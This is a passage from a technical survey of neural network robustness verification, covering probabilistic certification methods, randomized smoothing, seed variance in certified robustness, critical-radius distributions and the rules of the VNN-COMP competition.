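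The bound on p stays above zero however many samples are drawn. An adversary chooses the input, so a violation matters even if random sampling would rarely find it. In the two-input network at radius 1.251, 0.04% of the ball violates the property, and 10,000 samples contain no violation about 2% of the time. The claim that p is below 0.046% is then true, but the network is not robust. In the linear example with 784 pixels, p is about three ten-billionths, more than a million times smaller than the 0.046% bound, yet one PGD step finds a counterexample.

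### Estimating how rare violations are

Plain sampling says little about very rare violations except that they are rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate their share with multilevel splitting, a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for simulating particle transmission. It breaks one rare event into a series of common ones:

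1. Draw N random points from the ball and compute the margin at each.
2. Keep the tenth of the points with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N points again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

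Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of points that violate the property. In the 784-pixel example, nine full rounds and a last share of 0.3 would give an estimate of three ten-billionths. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per round, this takes about 100 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need more than three billion runs to find one violating point on average.

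If there are no counterexamples, the threshold never reaches zero. The method therefore stops once the estimate falls below a preset minimum (about 10^−109 in one experiment) and returns zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the properties have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion points took about three minutes per property and found no counterexamples for the eight properties with the rarest violations. Ten billion samples without a violation imply that the violating share is below 4.6 × 10^−10 at 99% confidence, but they don't rule out counterexamples, which all eight of these properties have.

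A result of zero doesn't come with a confidence level, because the random steps may leave all the points near one low-margin region while the counterexamples lie in another. The estimates are more useful for networks known to be imperfect, because they can show changes in robustness that a verifier returning "violated" each time would not. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network through certified training for radius 0.1 and found that its robustness at radius 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

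PROVERO, the tool in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* by Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), instead checks whether the violating share is at most θ. The user also picks a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if the share is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

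Estimating the share directly to this precision takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO avoids most of these by running coarse tests first. If θ is 0.1 and the true share is 0.3, a coarse test needs only 4,246 samples to determine that the share exceeds θ. PROVERO tries finer tests closer to θ only when the coarse ones are inconclusive.

Baluta and colleagues ran it on 38 networks with up to 50 million hidden units. It answered more than 95% of MNIST queries within ten minutes each, and more than 98% of queries about large photographs within 34 minutes. The verifier ERAN, run with zonotope bounds, left more than half of the MNIST queries undecided at radii above 0.05 and timed out on all the larger networks. But ERAN has to prove that there are no counterexamples at all, which is much harder.

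With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per MNIST query on average. A "yes" means the violating share is at most 0.11%, with 99% confidence. If no sample violates the property, the simple bound above gives the same guarantee after about 4,200 samples. PROVERO's extra samples are useful when some samples violate the property.

Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which PROVERO still finds a violating share below 0.1%. Across networks, this radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds, so it may help rank inputs or networks by robustness. However, it can be far from the critical radius. For linear margins like the 784-pixel example, the two radii would be perfectly correlated, but the sampled radius would be about 16 times too large.

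### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which builds on the family of methods that includes CROWN but uses samples within the proof itself. CROWN bases the chord above each unstable ReLU on a proven range for that ReLU's input. PT-LiRPA instead runs the network on random points from the ball, takes the lowest and highest values observed at each ReLU, and widens that range by a correction. The back-substitution that follows is unchanged.

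This replacement of the ranges is the exact point where the proof becomes a probabilistic claim. At radius 0.84, the linear bound for the two-input network is 2.5 − 3 × 0.84 = −0.02, so the query is unknown. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −1.68 to 1.68. With 1,000 random points, the most extreme sums would typically be around ±1.62. Without a correction, the chord would become z/2 + 0.81 and the margin bound

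m(x) ≥ 2.5 − (x1 + 1.62) ≥ 0.04.

The bound is now positive, and the network is robust at this radius. But the reasoning is invalid, because at the corner (0.84, 0.84) the first ReLU outputs 1.68, which is above the supposed upper line's value of 1.65.

Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees for sampled ranges. The weaker one needs no correction. By a result that Wilks published in 1942, which has the same form as the bound on p above, the observed range contains the values for all but a small share of the ball. (Their formula strictly covers one end of the range. For both ends together, 10,000 samples at 99% confidence give a share of 0.066%, not 0.046%.)

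The experiments use the stronger guarantee, which covers every point in the ball. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to estimate how far the true minimum and maximum may lie beyond the most extreme samples, based on the spacing of those samples. Each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p, where p is now a setting rather than the violating share. For a network with m ReLUs, all the ranges are correct together with probability at least 1 − 2mp. If they are, the margin bound holds for any input an adversary might choose from the ball. The probability refers to the random draw of the samples, not to a share of the ball.

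This guarantee depends on an assumption about how the values are distributed near their extremes. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since a finite sample cannot rule out a narrow dip between sampled points. In high dimensions, the samples may also be far from the extremes. In the 784-pixel example, the worst of 350,000 samples would typically lower the margin by about 75ε, while the worst corner lowers it by 784ε, so the correction would have to account for most of the drop.

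The correction can fail even in two dimensions. In a worked example by Marzari and colleagues, the first unit computes 2·x1 + x2, with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 3. Its true range is −5 to 7, but the corrected range from 10,000 samples is −5.02 to 6.99. The final lower bound of −34.91 is still valid because the true minimum is −33. But interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of any unit in the first layer, so any tighter sampled range there is wrong.

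The main experiment compares the largest radius that each method certifies, averaged over ten images per network. PROVEN is an earlier probabilistic method that also builds on linear bounds. "Smoothing" refers to randomized smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier.

| ReLU network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 units | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
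| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 units | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| CIFAR, 5 × 2,048 units | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR, 7 × 1,024 units | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

The largest gain over PROVEN is a factor of 3.31, on the five-layer CIFAR network, and the smallest is negligible. Marzari and colleagues took PROVEN's figures from its original paper because its code was not available. The comparison includes no upper bounds from an attack, so it does not show whether any of the larger radii exceed the critical radius.

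The stated confidence of at least 99% for the whole network is hard to reconcile with another of their results. With m = 1,024 ReLUs, 1 − 2mp reaches 99% only if p is below about 0.000005. Yet when they varied p on the smaller MNIST network, PT-LiRPA's bounds were already looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below 0.005, because higher confidence requires a larger correction. In a related experiment, they set p to 0.01 and described the final results as at least 99% certain. At that setting 2mp is about 20, so the formula gives no guarantee for the network as a whole.

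They also built PT-LiRPA into α,β-CROWN and ran it on queries from past competitions. On 96 queries about two large image networks, plain α,β-CROWN proved 84, found counterexamples for 4 and left 8 unknown. With sampled ranges, it declared all 8 robust, and the total time fell from about 50 to 14 minutes. Those 8 answers may well be right, but they are unproved. Branch and bound also adds a risk that the formula leaves out, because the verifier samples new ranges for every case it splits off, and each new set could be wrong.

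### Conformal output sets

Conformal inference predicts a range for a new observation from earlier observations of the same kind. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of the verifier NNV that uses conformal inference for networks too large for exact analysis. The mode only needs to run the network, so it works for any architecture. NNV's developers say in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that this mode can give only probabilistic guarantees. Their newer Python tool, n2v, offers a similar mode.

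Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, present one version of the method, from the same research group. It applies to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on about 4,000 random inputs from the ball and enclose the outputs in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them.
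2. Define a surrogate network, which runs the original one and then moves any output outside the hull to the nearest point in it.
3. Run both on 8,000 new random inputs and record how far they differ.
4. Choose a box of errors large enough for all but the worst of these 8,000 inputs, and enlarge the hull by this box.
5. Call a pixel robust if its original class has the highest score throughout the enlarged set.

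The hull always contains the surrogate's outputs by construction. The guarantee is probabilistic because the size of the box in step 4 comes from samples. With 99.7% confidence over the draw of the 8,000 inputs, the enlarged set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the ball in the same way. If the box had to fit all 8,000 inputs, the confidence would be 1 − 0.999^8000, or 99.97%, by the same calculation as for clean samples. Allowing one exception lowers it to 99.7%.

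The guarantee covers all the pixels together. Separate guarantees for the 262,144 pixels of a lung image would each need a far smaller error probability. Hashemi and colleagues analysed a lung-image network with 15 million parameters in 5.6 minutes on average, and a street-scene network with 12.5 million in 18 minutes. An earlier version of the method, which trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate and computed its output set with NNV, ran out of time or memory on perturbations of this size.

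The output set is unnecessary for an ordinary robustness query about a single class. If none of the 8,000 inputs violates the property, the simple bound limits the violating share to 0.073% at the same confidence, slightly better than the 0.1% from the output set. The output set is worth computing when the same samples will be used to check many properties of the output. With either method, the remaining share may include the input that an adversary would choose.

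### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers adversarially chosen perturbations, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier built from the original network. The version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network is most likely to output on the noisy input.

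Suppose that this class has probability at least q, with q above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noise by r. The clouds before and after the move overlap, so the probability of the class can fall only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). The worst case is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. The probability stays above one half until r reaches R.

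Nobody can compute q exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. If the network gives the same class on all of 100,000 noisy copies, the bound for clean samples puts q above 99.993% with a failure probability of 0.1%, and R is about 3.8σ. A failure means that an unlucky draw of noise made the estimated bound on q, and therefore R, too large. If that doesn't happen, the certificate holds for every input within distance R.

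The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may have a counterexample right next to the input. The smoothing radii in the table above are therefore for different classifiers from the other radii. Baluta and colleagues point out that smoothing can favour the less robust of two networks. A network with a tiny violating region close to the input may give a better smoothed classifier than one with a much larger violating region further away.

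Smoothing also slows each prediction, since the classifier has to run the network many times, and too much noise lowers accuracy. Another limitation is that the guarantee is in the L2 norm, which gives only a small L-infinity radius for images. With σ = 0.25, the largest R in the example is about 0.95. For an MNIST image, the corners of an L-infinity ball with radius ε are at an L2 distance of 28ε, so this certificate covers an L-infinity radius of only 0.034.

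### Random noise and adversaries

Webb and colleagues argue that a network for recognising objects in front of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and would probably be too large to verify even if it had none. The manufacturer must still decide whether the network is safe to use, and a low enough failure probability may be acceptable. Baluta and colleagues cite proposals for road safety standards that set such failure rates. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider worst-case robustness too strict when there is no attacker, because some nearby inputs hardly ever occur. They propose a guarantee over the whole distribution of inputs instead.

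This is a good argument when the disturbances are random and the samples resemble them. Uniform noise largely cancels out across many pixels, but a smudge on the lens or a change in lighting changes neighbouring pixels together and may cancel much less. A failure rate estimated with uniform noise can therefore be far below the real one, even without an adversary.

The share must also be small enough for the number of times the network runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, so even if the bound of 0.046% held for every picture, it would allow about 50 errors an hour. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 4.6 billion clean samples for each input, which is rarely practical for a large network.

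The size of the violating region is the wrong quantity to measure against an adversary. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more in that setting, and that their method can miss counterexamples in a region that is too small to detect or has no volume. A defender who needs a guarantee against an adversary can look for a proof about the network itself, or use a smoothed classifier and accept its small failure probability.

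## Measurements over a test set: choosing inputs and radii

Verified accuracy is an average over test inputs at a single radius, so it depends on which inputs and which radius the researchers choose.

### Which inputs, and how many

A single query can take hours, so researchers rarely run a complete verifier on a whole test set. Many use the first 100 test images. Others draw images at random, sometimes with the same number from each class. Some leave out images that the network misclassifies, which raises the reported share of images verified as robust.

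Using the first 100 images prevents anyone from picking easy ones and makes results comparable across papers. But anything unusual about those 100 images then affects the results of every paper that uses them. MNIST's creators noted that the first 5,000 of its 10,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so results on the first 100 are probably somewhat better than on the full set.

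Random draws avoid this bias but still leave sampling error. If a verifier proves 60 of 100 random images robust, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share it would prove among all similar images runs from about 50% to 69%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many images. At the same 60% rate, the interval extends about three percentage points either way with 1,000 images and about one point with 10,000.

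This error adds to the gap between proofs and attacks. Suppose the verifier proves 60 of the 100 images robust and an attack leaves 75 without a known counterexample. For these 100 images, robust accuracy lies between 60% and 75%. For all similar images, it could plausibly be from 50% to 82%.

A comparison between two networks is less certain than either network's score. If each network is tested on a separate random sample of 100 images, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Testing both on the same images reduces the margin, because some images are hard for most networks.

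### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training also involves chance, because the random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed affects the number of proofs. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and another ten to recognise frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the frost images.

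They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per query. They correlated each network's number of proofs on the first 50 images with its number on the last 50. A correlation near 1 means the networks with the most proofs in one half also had the most in the other.

| Dataset | Radius | Mean proofs per 100 images | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
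|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

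On MNIST, the standard deviation in certified robustness reached 28.9 points, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. The best and worst networks differed by up to 83 points in certified robustness. The high correlations show that these differences come from the networks rather than from the choice of the 100 images.

The frost results are harder to interpret. Even if all ten networks were equally robust overall, each would be robust on a somewhat different set of images, and this alone could produce a standard deviation of up to five points. At most radii, the observed spread is only slightly larger than that. The correlations are then weak because 50 images are too few to rank networks that are only a few points apart. Ten networks are also too few to measure a weak correlation precisely. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and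 Cao are right to warn that a lucky frost network may lose its lead on new images. The most likely reason is that much of the lead came from the choice of images.

The contrast with accuracy on MNIST is real but exaggerated. The networks had nearly equal accuracy partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. Le and Cao also chose radii at which the share of inputs proved robust falls steeply. The mean score drops by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, so a shift of 0.001 in a network's critical radii, a seventh of the midpoint radius, changes its score by roughly 30 points. All the networks would score near 100 at much smaller radii and near 0 at much larger ones, so the spread would almost vanish. The scores count only proofs completed within five minutes, so some of the spread may also reflect how easy each network is to verify.

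Le and Cao list eleven papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026, none of which gives confidence intervals. Each paper's largest improvement is between 2.04 and 9.85 points. The MNIST spread is larger than all of these, so they consider such improvements across the field likely to be unconvincing.

This goes further than the experiment allows, because Le and Cao trained all twenty networks in the ordinary way, with the cross-entropy loss. That loss does not control how a network behaves throughout a ball, so robustness is largely left to chance. Certified training pushes every run towards provable robustness, which may make the spread much smaller, but it may not, since some certified losses are hard to optimise.

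The conclusion depends heavily on the standard deviation between seeds under certified training, which has not been measured. If it were 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 7 points, and an 8-point improvement could easily be due to chance. If it were 0.5 points, the same improvement would be more than ten times its standard error. Training several networks per method and reporting the spread, as Le and Cao recommend, would show whether each paper's improvement is larger than the variation between seeds.

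The random seed matters for claims about training methods, but a proof about a particular network holds regardless of its seed. Le and Cao object to picking the seed that yields the most proofs, because this is tuning on the test set. A developer can avoid that by choosing a network on one set of images and measuring it on another. The MNIST correlations suggest that the best network on the first set would usually be the best on the second.

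### From local checks to unseen inputs

Verified accuracy on random images, with its confidence interval, already applies to unseen inputs, but it doesn't distinguish between them. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) derives a radius for each new input from the network's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the predicted class.

They sample many inputs and record two numbers for each: the network's confidence, and the distance to the nearest counterexample according to some local check. Each input becomes a point in a plane. Take the claim that inputs with confidence of at least κ are robust up to radius ρ. The inputs that violate it all lie in one corner region of the plane, where confidence is high and the distance is small. If the sample is large enough, it very probably contains a point from every such region that holds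 at least a share t of all inputs. A region without any sampled points then holds less than t. The required number of samples s is the smallest one that satisfies

s ≥ 2/(t·ln 2) · [ln(2/δ) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−st/8))],

where δ is the allowed probability of error. The size of the images, the number of classes and the network do not appear in the formula, because the corner regions have the same simple shape in every case.

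With δ = 0.01 and t = 0.0001, the method needs 989,534 local checks. If at least 1% of inputs reach the confidence threshold, fewer than 1% of those inputs violate the claim. A looser version, with t = 0.0025 and a threshold that at least 5% of inputs reach, needs 31,635 checks and limits violations to 5% of those inputs. For a single radius and threshold fixed in advance, the simple bound for clean samples needs only about 53,000 checks instead of 989,534. The extra checks make the claim valid for every combination of radius and threshold at once, so the researchers can choose the combination after seeing the results.

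The meaning of the claim depends on the local check. Blohm and colleagues used PGD for the version with nearly a million checks, so that result concerns the distance at which PGD would succeed on new inputs. PGD may miss closer counterexamples. For the looser version, they used the bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA, which proves a radius for each sampled input, so that result concerns how often the library would prove a given radius on new inputs.

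The samples must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the new inputs. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million unseen images, so they added random noise to held-out training images, which for CIFAR-10 means about 100 noisy copies of each. Their theory allows for a difference between the two distributions. If no event differs in probability by more than Λ between them, and a share p of inputs reaches the threshold, the limit on violations rises from t/p to

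(t + Λ)/(p − Λ).

For the stricter version, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes the claim trivially true. Noisy and clean images are easy to tell apart, so the true Λ is probably much larger than that. The formal guarantee therefore covers noisy images, and only experiments can show whether it also holds for clean ones.

Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters and compared the results with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. With an error probability of 1%, we would expect two or three failures, but there were 19, many of them from a few splits of the data. The violations were small. In the worst case, 1.7% of confident test inputs had counterexamples within the promised radius, compared with the 1% the guarantee allowed.

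### Where the usual radii come from

Digital images usually store each brightness or colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, allows a change of one brightness level. A radius of 8/255 allows eight levels, about 3% of the range.

Madry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in their work on adversarial training, and many later papers adopted it. For MNIST they used 0.3. This large radius is feasible because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a network that rounds them to the nearer extreme can ignore a change of 0.3. Melis and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where verified accuracy was much higher, and used 1/255 for TinyImageNet. These radii are conventions that make papers comparable, not estimates of how much an attacker or a dirty lens would change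 an image.

A ball with a radius below 1/255 contains no 8-bit image other than the original. All the frost results above use radii this small. Such proofs may still be useful, because resizing and other processing can produce values between two 8-bit levels.

The MNIST results show a related effect. For 8-bit images, radii of 0.006 and 0.007 allow the same set of perturbed images, since neither allows a change of two levels. Yet the mean number of proofs fell from 81.6 at 0.006 to 54.3 at 0.007. The verifier also has to cover the values between levels, and the larger ball contains more of them.

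The distance between classes limits how large the radius can sensibly be. Suppose two images of different classes differ by at most d in every pixel. The image halfway between them differs from each by at most d/2, so it lies in both balls when the radius is d/2 or more. A network that was robust and correct on both images would then have to give the halfway image two classes. Robust accuracy can therefore reach 100% only if the radius is below half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

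On MNIST, the usual radius of 0.1 passes this test. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured a difference of 0.33 between the two most similar test images, which rules out conflicts at radii up to 0.16. At 0.3, a conflict is possible if two images of different classes are within 0.6 of each other. A limit calculated from a test set is optimistic, however, because images outside the set may be closer together.

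### When the true label changes inside the ball

A ball can be too large even if it contains no labelled image of another class. A few faint strokes can turn a 1 into an image that most people would read as a 7. If the ball around the 1 contains such an image, a network that correctly classifies it as a 7 fails the robustness query, and a proof that a network is robust on the ball is also a proof that it misclassifies this image.

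Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on up to 1,000 random images for each of three MNIST networks, at radii 0.03 and 0.05, and three CIFAR-10 networks, at radius 0.03. Nine other classifiers then labeled the MNIST counterexamples, and thirteen labeled the CIFAR-10 counterexamples. If about 30% of these classifiers gave a counterexample the same label as the tested network, Afzal and colleagues considered that label acceptable and counted the counterexample as a false alarm.

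For the smallest MNIST network at radius 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were false alarms. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, 12 of 615 (1.95%) were false alarms. Afzal and colleagues present these percentages as the results for the whole benchmarks, but the counts in their tables give overall rates of 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

Using classifiers to judge counterexamples is questionable, because a counterexample that fools one network often fools others too. Afzal and colleagues therefore inspected the counterexamples for these two networks by eye. On MNIST, they rejected 13 of the 48 false alarms and found 44 more that the classifiers had missed. The total was then 79 false alarms out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. On CIFAR-10, the share rose to 5.7%.

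They then changed the query to allow any label that the judges accepted for the original image. For the same MNIST network and radius, this raised the number of proofs only from 294 to 307, out of 993 images. For nearly all the other images, the verifier found a different counterexample with a label that the judges did not accept. Ambiguous images therefore explain very little of this network's lack of robustness. However, the radii of 0.03 and 0.05 are small for MNIST, and the objection is stronger at 0.3, which the experiment did not cover.

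### Searching for the critical radius

Researchers can search for each input's critical radius instead of fixing a radius in advance. They usually run a binary search over a list of possible radii.

With 200 radii, there are 201 possible results, because the network may be robust at anywhere from none of them to all 200, starting with the smallest. Each query can halve the number of possible results, so eight queries are enough, since 2^8 is 256.

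An attack can shorten the search. Suppose PGD finds a counterexample at the 15th radius. The network then fails at the 15th radius and all larger ones, and 15 possible results remain, which takes at most four queries. If the network is in fact robust up to the 9th radius, the search could go as follows:

1. The verifier proves the 8th radius, so the result is between 8 and 14.
2. It finds a counterexample at the 12th, so the result is between 8 and 11.
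3. It finds a counterexample at the 10th, so the result is 8 or 9.
4. It proves the 9th, so the result is 9.

The result is as valid as one from the full search. If PGD fails, the search still needs up to eight queries. Each query can also take less computation if the verifier reuses clauses from larger radii, as Elsaleh and colleagues do.

In practice, some queries end without an answer, and the search then has to try another radius nearby. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for each of 1,147 combinations of a network and an MNIST training image. A search took 12.68 queries on average instead of 8, and 74 in the worst case. Most of the extra queries came from the 39% of queries that ran out of memory.

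Running two queries at once, at different radii, cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours. If the verifier proves robustness at the larger radius first, it can cancel the query at the smaller one. It can also cancel the larger query if it finds a counterexample at the smaller radius. Total computing time rose by about a quarter because some work was redundant.

### Distributions of critical radii

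Bosman and colleagues used this search to study how critical radii vary between images. They began with twelve ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks, whose test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly. They gave the branch-and-bound verifier BaB one hour of processor time per query. Failed queries left a wider interval than usual around the critical radius in only 2.6% of cases.

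The mean critical radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across twelve networks. For eleven of them, a statistical test gave no evidence against a log-normal distribution of the radii, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under such a distribution, most images have fairly small critical radii and a few have much larger ones.

With about 100 images, however, this test rejects a log-normal shape only if the observed distribution departs from it by roughly 14 percentage points somewhere. Bosman and colleagues also tried 400 further training images for five of the networks, and the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples of rounded values. Another possible explanation is that the log-normal curve fits the distribution well but not exactly.

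They also found no significant difference between training and test images, although the mean was lower on test images for ten of the twelve networks and about equal for the other two. There may be a real difference that the statistical test was too weak to detect. But all twelve networks used the same 100 test images, so the pattern may only mean that those images are harder.

An image that is fragile for one network may not be fragile for another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the critical radii of the same test images averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Researchers therefore can't pick one set of fragile images to test every network. The moderate correlation also limits the benefit of comparing two networks on the same images.

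Bosman and colleagues then studied adversarial training, using PGD and a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They tested fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. They kept the same verifier for the fully connected MNIST networks and used α,β-CROWN, with a limit of one hour per query, for all the others. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they searched in steps of one brightness level.

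Adversarial training greatly increased the critical radii of the fully connected MNIST networks. For the network relu_4_1024, the mean critical radius on test images rose from about 0.07 to 0.223 with FGSM and 0.290 with PGD. The PGD mean is higher only because misclassified images are excluded. The FGSM network classified all 100 images correctly, while the PGD network classified only 77 correctly. If misclassified images are given a critical radius of zero, both networks average 0.223.

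The shape of the distribution also changed, but not consistently. On test images, the two fully connected MNIST networks no longer fitted a log-normal distribution after adversarial training. One of the traffic-sign networks fitted it only after adversarial training.

Timeouts make many of these results uncertain. When they leave a gap between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius with a known counterexample, Bosman and colleagues record the proved radius, so timeouts can only lower the reported critical radius. For the smaller of the two MNIST networks, timeouts left such a gap for 5% of test images after ordinary training and 35% after PGD training. For one of the fully connected traffic-sign networks, the share rose from 63% to 85%, and the average gap grew from 0.010 to 0.029, or about seven brightness levels.

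Gaps of this size can be larger than the effect being measured. The mean critical radius of a small convolutional MNIST network was 0.138 after ordinary training and 0.159 after adversarial training, an improvement of 0.021. But the average gap for the adversarially trained network was 0.037, so the true improvement may be more than twice as large as reported.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier often settled none of the queries for an image. For a fully connected network, this happened for 30% of test images after ordinary training and 62% after PGD training. Bosman and colleagues therefore excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. They did not replace these images with easier ones, because the results would then describe only images that are easy to verify.

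### How the radius can reverse a ranking

Critical radii show why a single value of ε can mislead. Suppose two networks have the following critical radii on ten test inputs, with zero for a misclassified input:

- Network A: 0.021, 0.023, 0.026, 0.028, 0.031, 0.033, 0.035, 0.037, 0.041, 0.044
- Network B: 0, 0.004, 0.007, 0.016, 0.042, 0.053, 0.061, 0.074, 0.092, 0.118

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of inputs whose critical radius is at least ε.

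| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 50% |

Testing only at radius 0.01 would put A far ahead, testing only at 0.03 would show a tie, and testing only at 0.05 would suggest that A has no robustness. B has the higher mean critical radius, 0.047 against 0.032, even though it fails on three inputs at a radius where A fails on none. If small disturbances are common and large ones rare, A is the better choice.

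Real networks can also change rank as the radius grows. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues drew 100 random MNIST images from each of the ten classes. At radius 0.012, the network mnist-net had a robust accuracy of 94.8%, and relu_4_1024 had 93.9%. At 0.04, mnist-net had 40.4% and relu_4_1024 had 71.9%. With 1,000 images, mnist-net's 0.9-point lead at the smaller radius is within sampling error, but relu_4_1024's 31.5-point lead at the larger one is not.

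Averages over all classes can also hide differences between them. In the same study, the distributions of critical radii differed significantly between digits, and these differences varied between networks. A network that recognises all digits about equally well may still be much easier to fool on one of them. This matters more for traffic signs, where some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

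Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose a different single number, the radius at which a chosen share of correctly classified inputs (the tolerance, for example 5%) has already failed. An engineer may find it easier to state an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable change in pixel values, which is needed to measure the share of robust inputs at a fixed radius. By the new measure, mnist-net and relu_4_1024 are equally robust, although their shares of robust inputs at radius 0.04 differ by more than 30 percentage points.

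A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the 5th percentile because few inputs fall below it. With 100 critical radii, the 95% confidence interval runs from the second-smallest value to the eleventh-smallest. In tests on three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 inputs to reliably tell which of two networks was more robust. About 100 were enough if they assumed a log-normal distribution, because the shape of the whole distribution then helps to estimate its lower end. For the adversarially trained MNIST networks whose radii did not fit a log-normal distribution, this assumption could give the wrong radius.

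## Competition results and how their benchmarks are filtered

The choice of inputs and radii also affects comparisons between verifiers. The main comparison is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on the same queries and on machines that cost the same to rent.

### The rules

Tool developers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and set a time limit for each query. The limits within one benchmark should total at most six hours. This leaves 116 seconds for each query about the aircraft networks, and 20 minutes for each of 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

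A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and thirteen tools took part. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 main-track benchmarks and seven tools for the previous year. Some benchmarks have nothing to do with adversarial perturbations and test, for example, whether a controller keeps a drone stable or whether a network that helps run a database stays within an error limit. The overall score therefore measures skill at verification in general.

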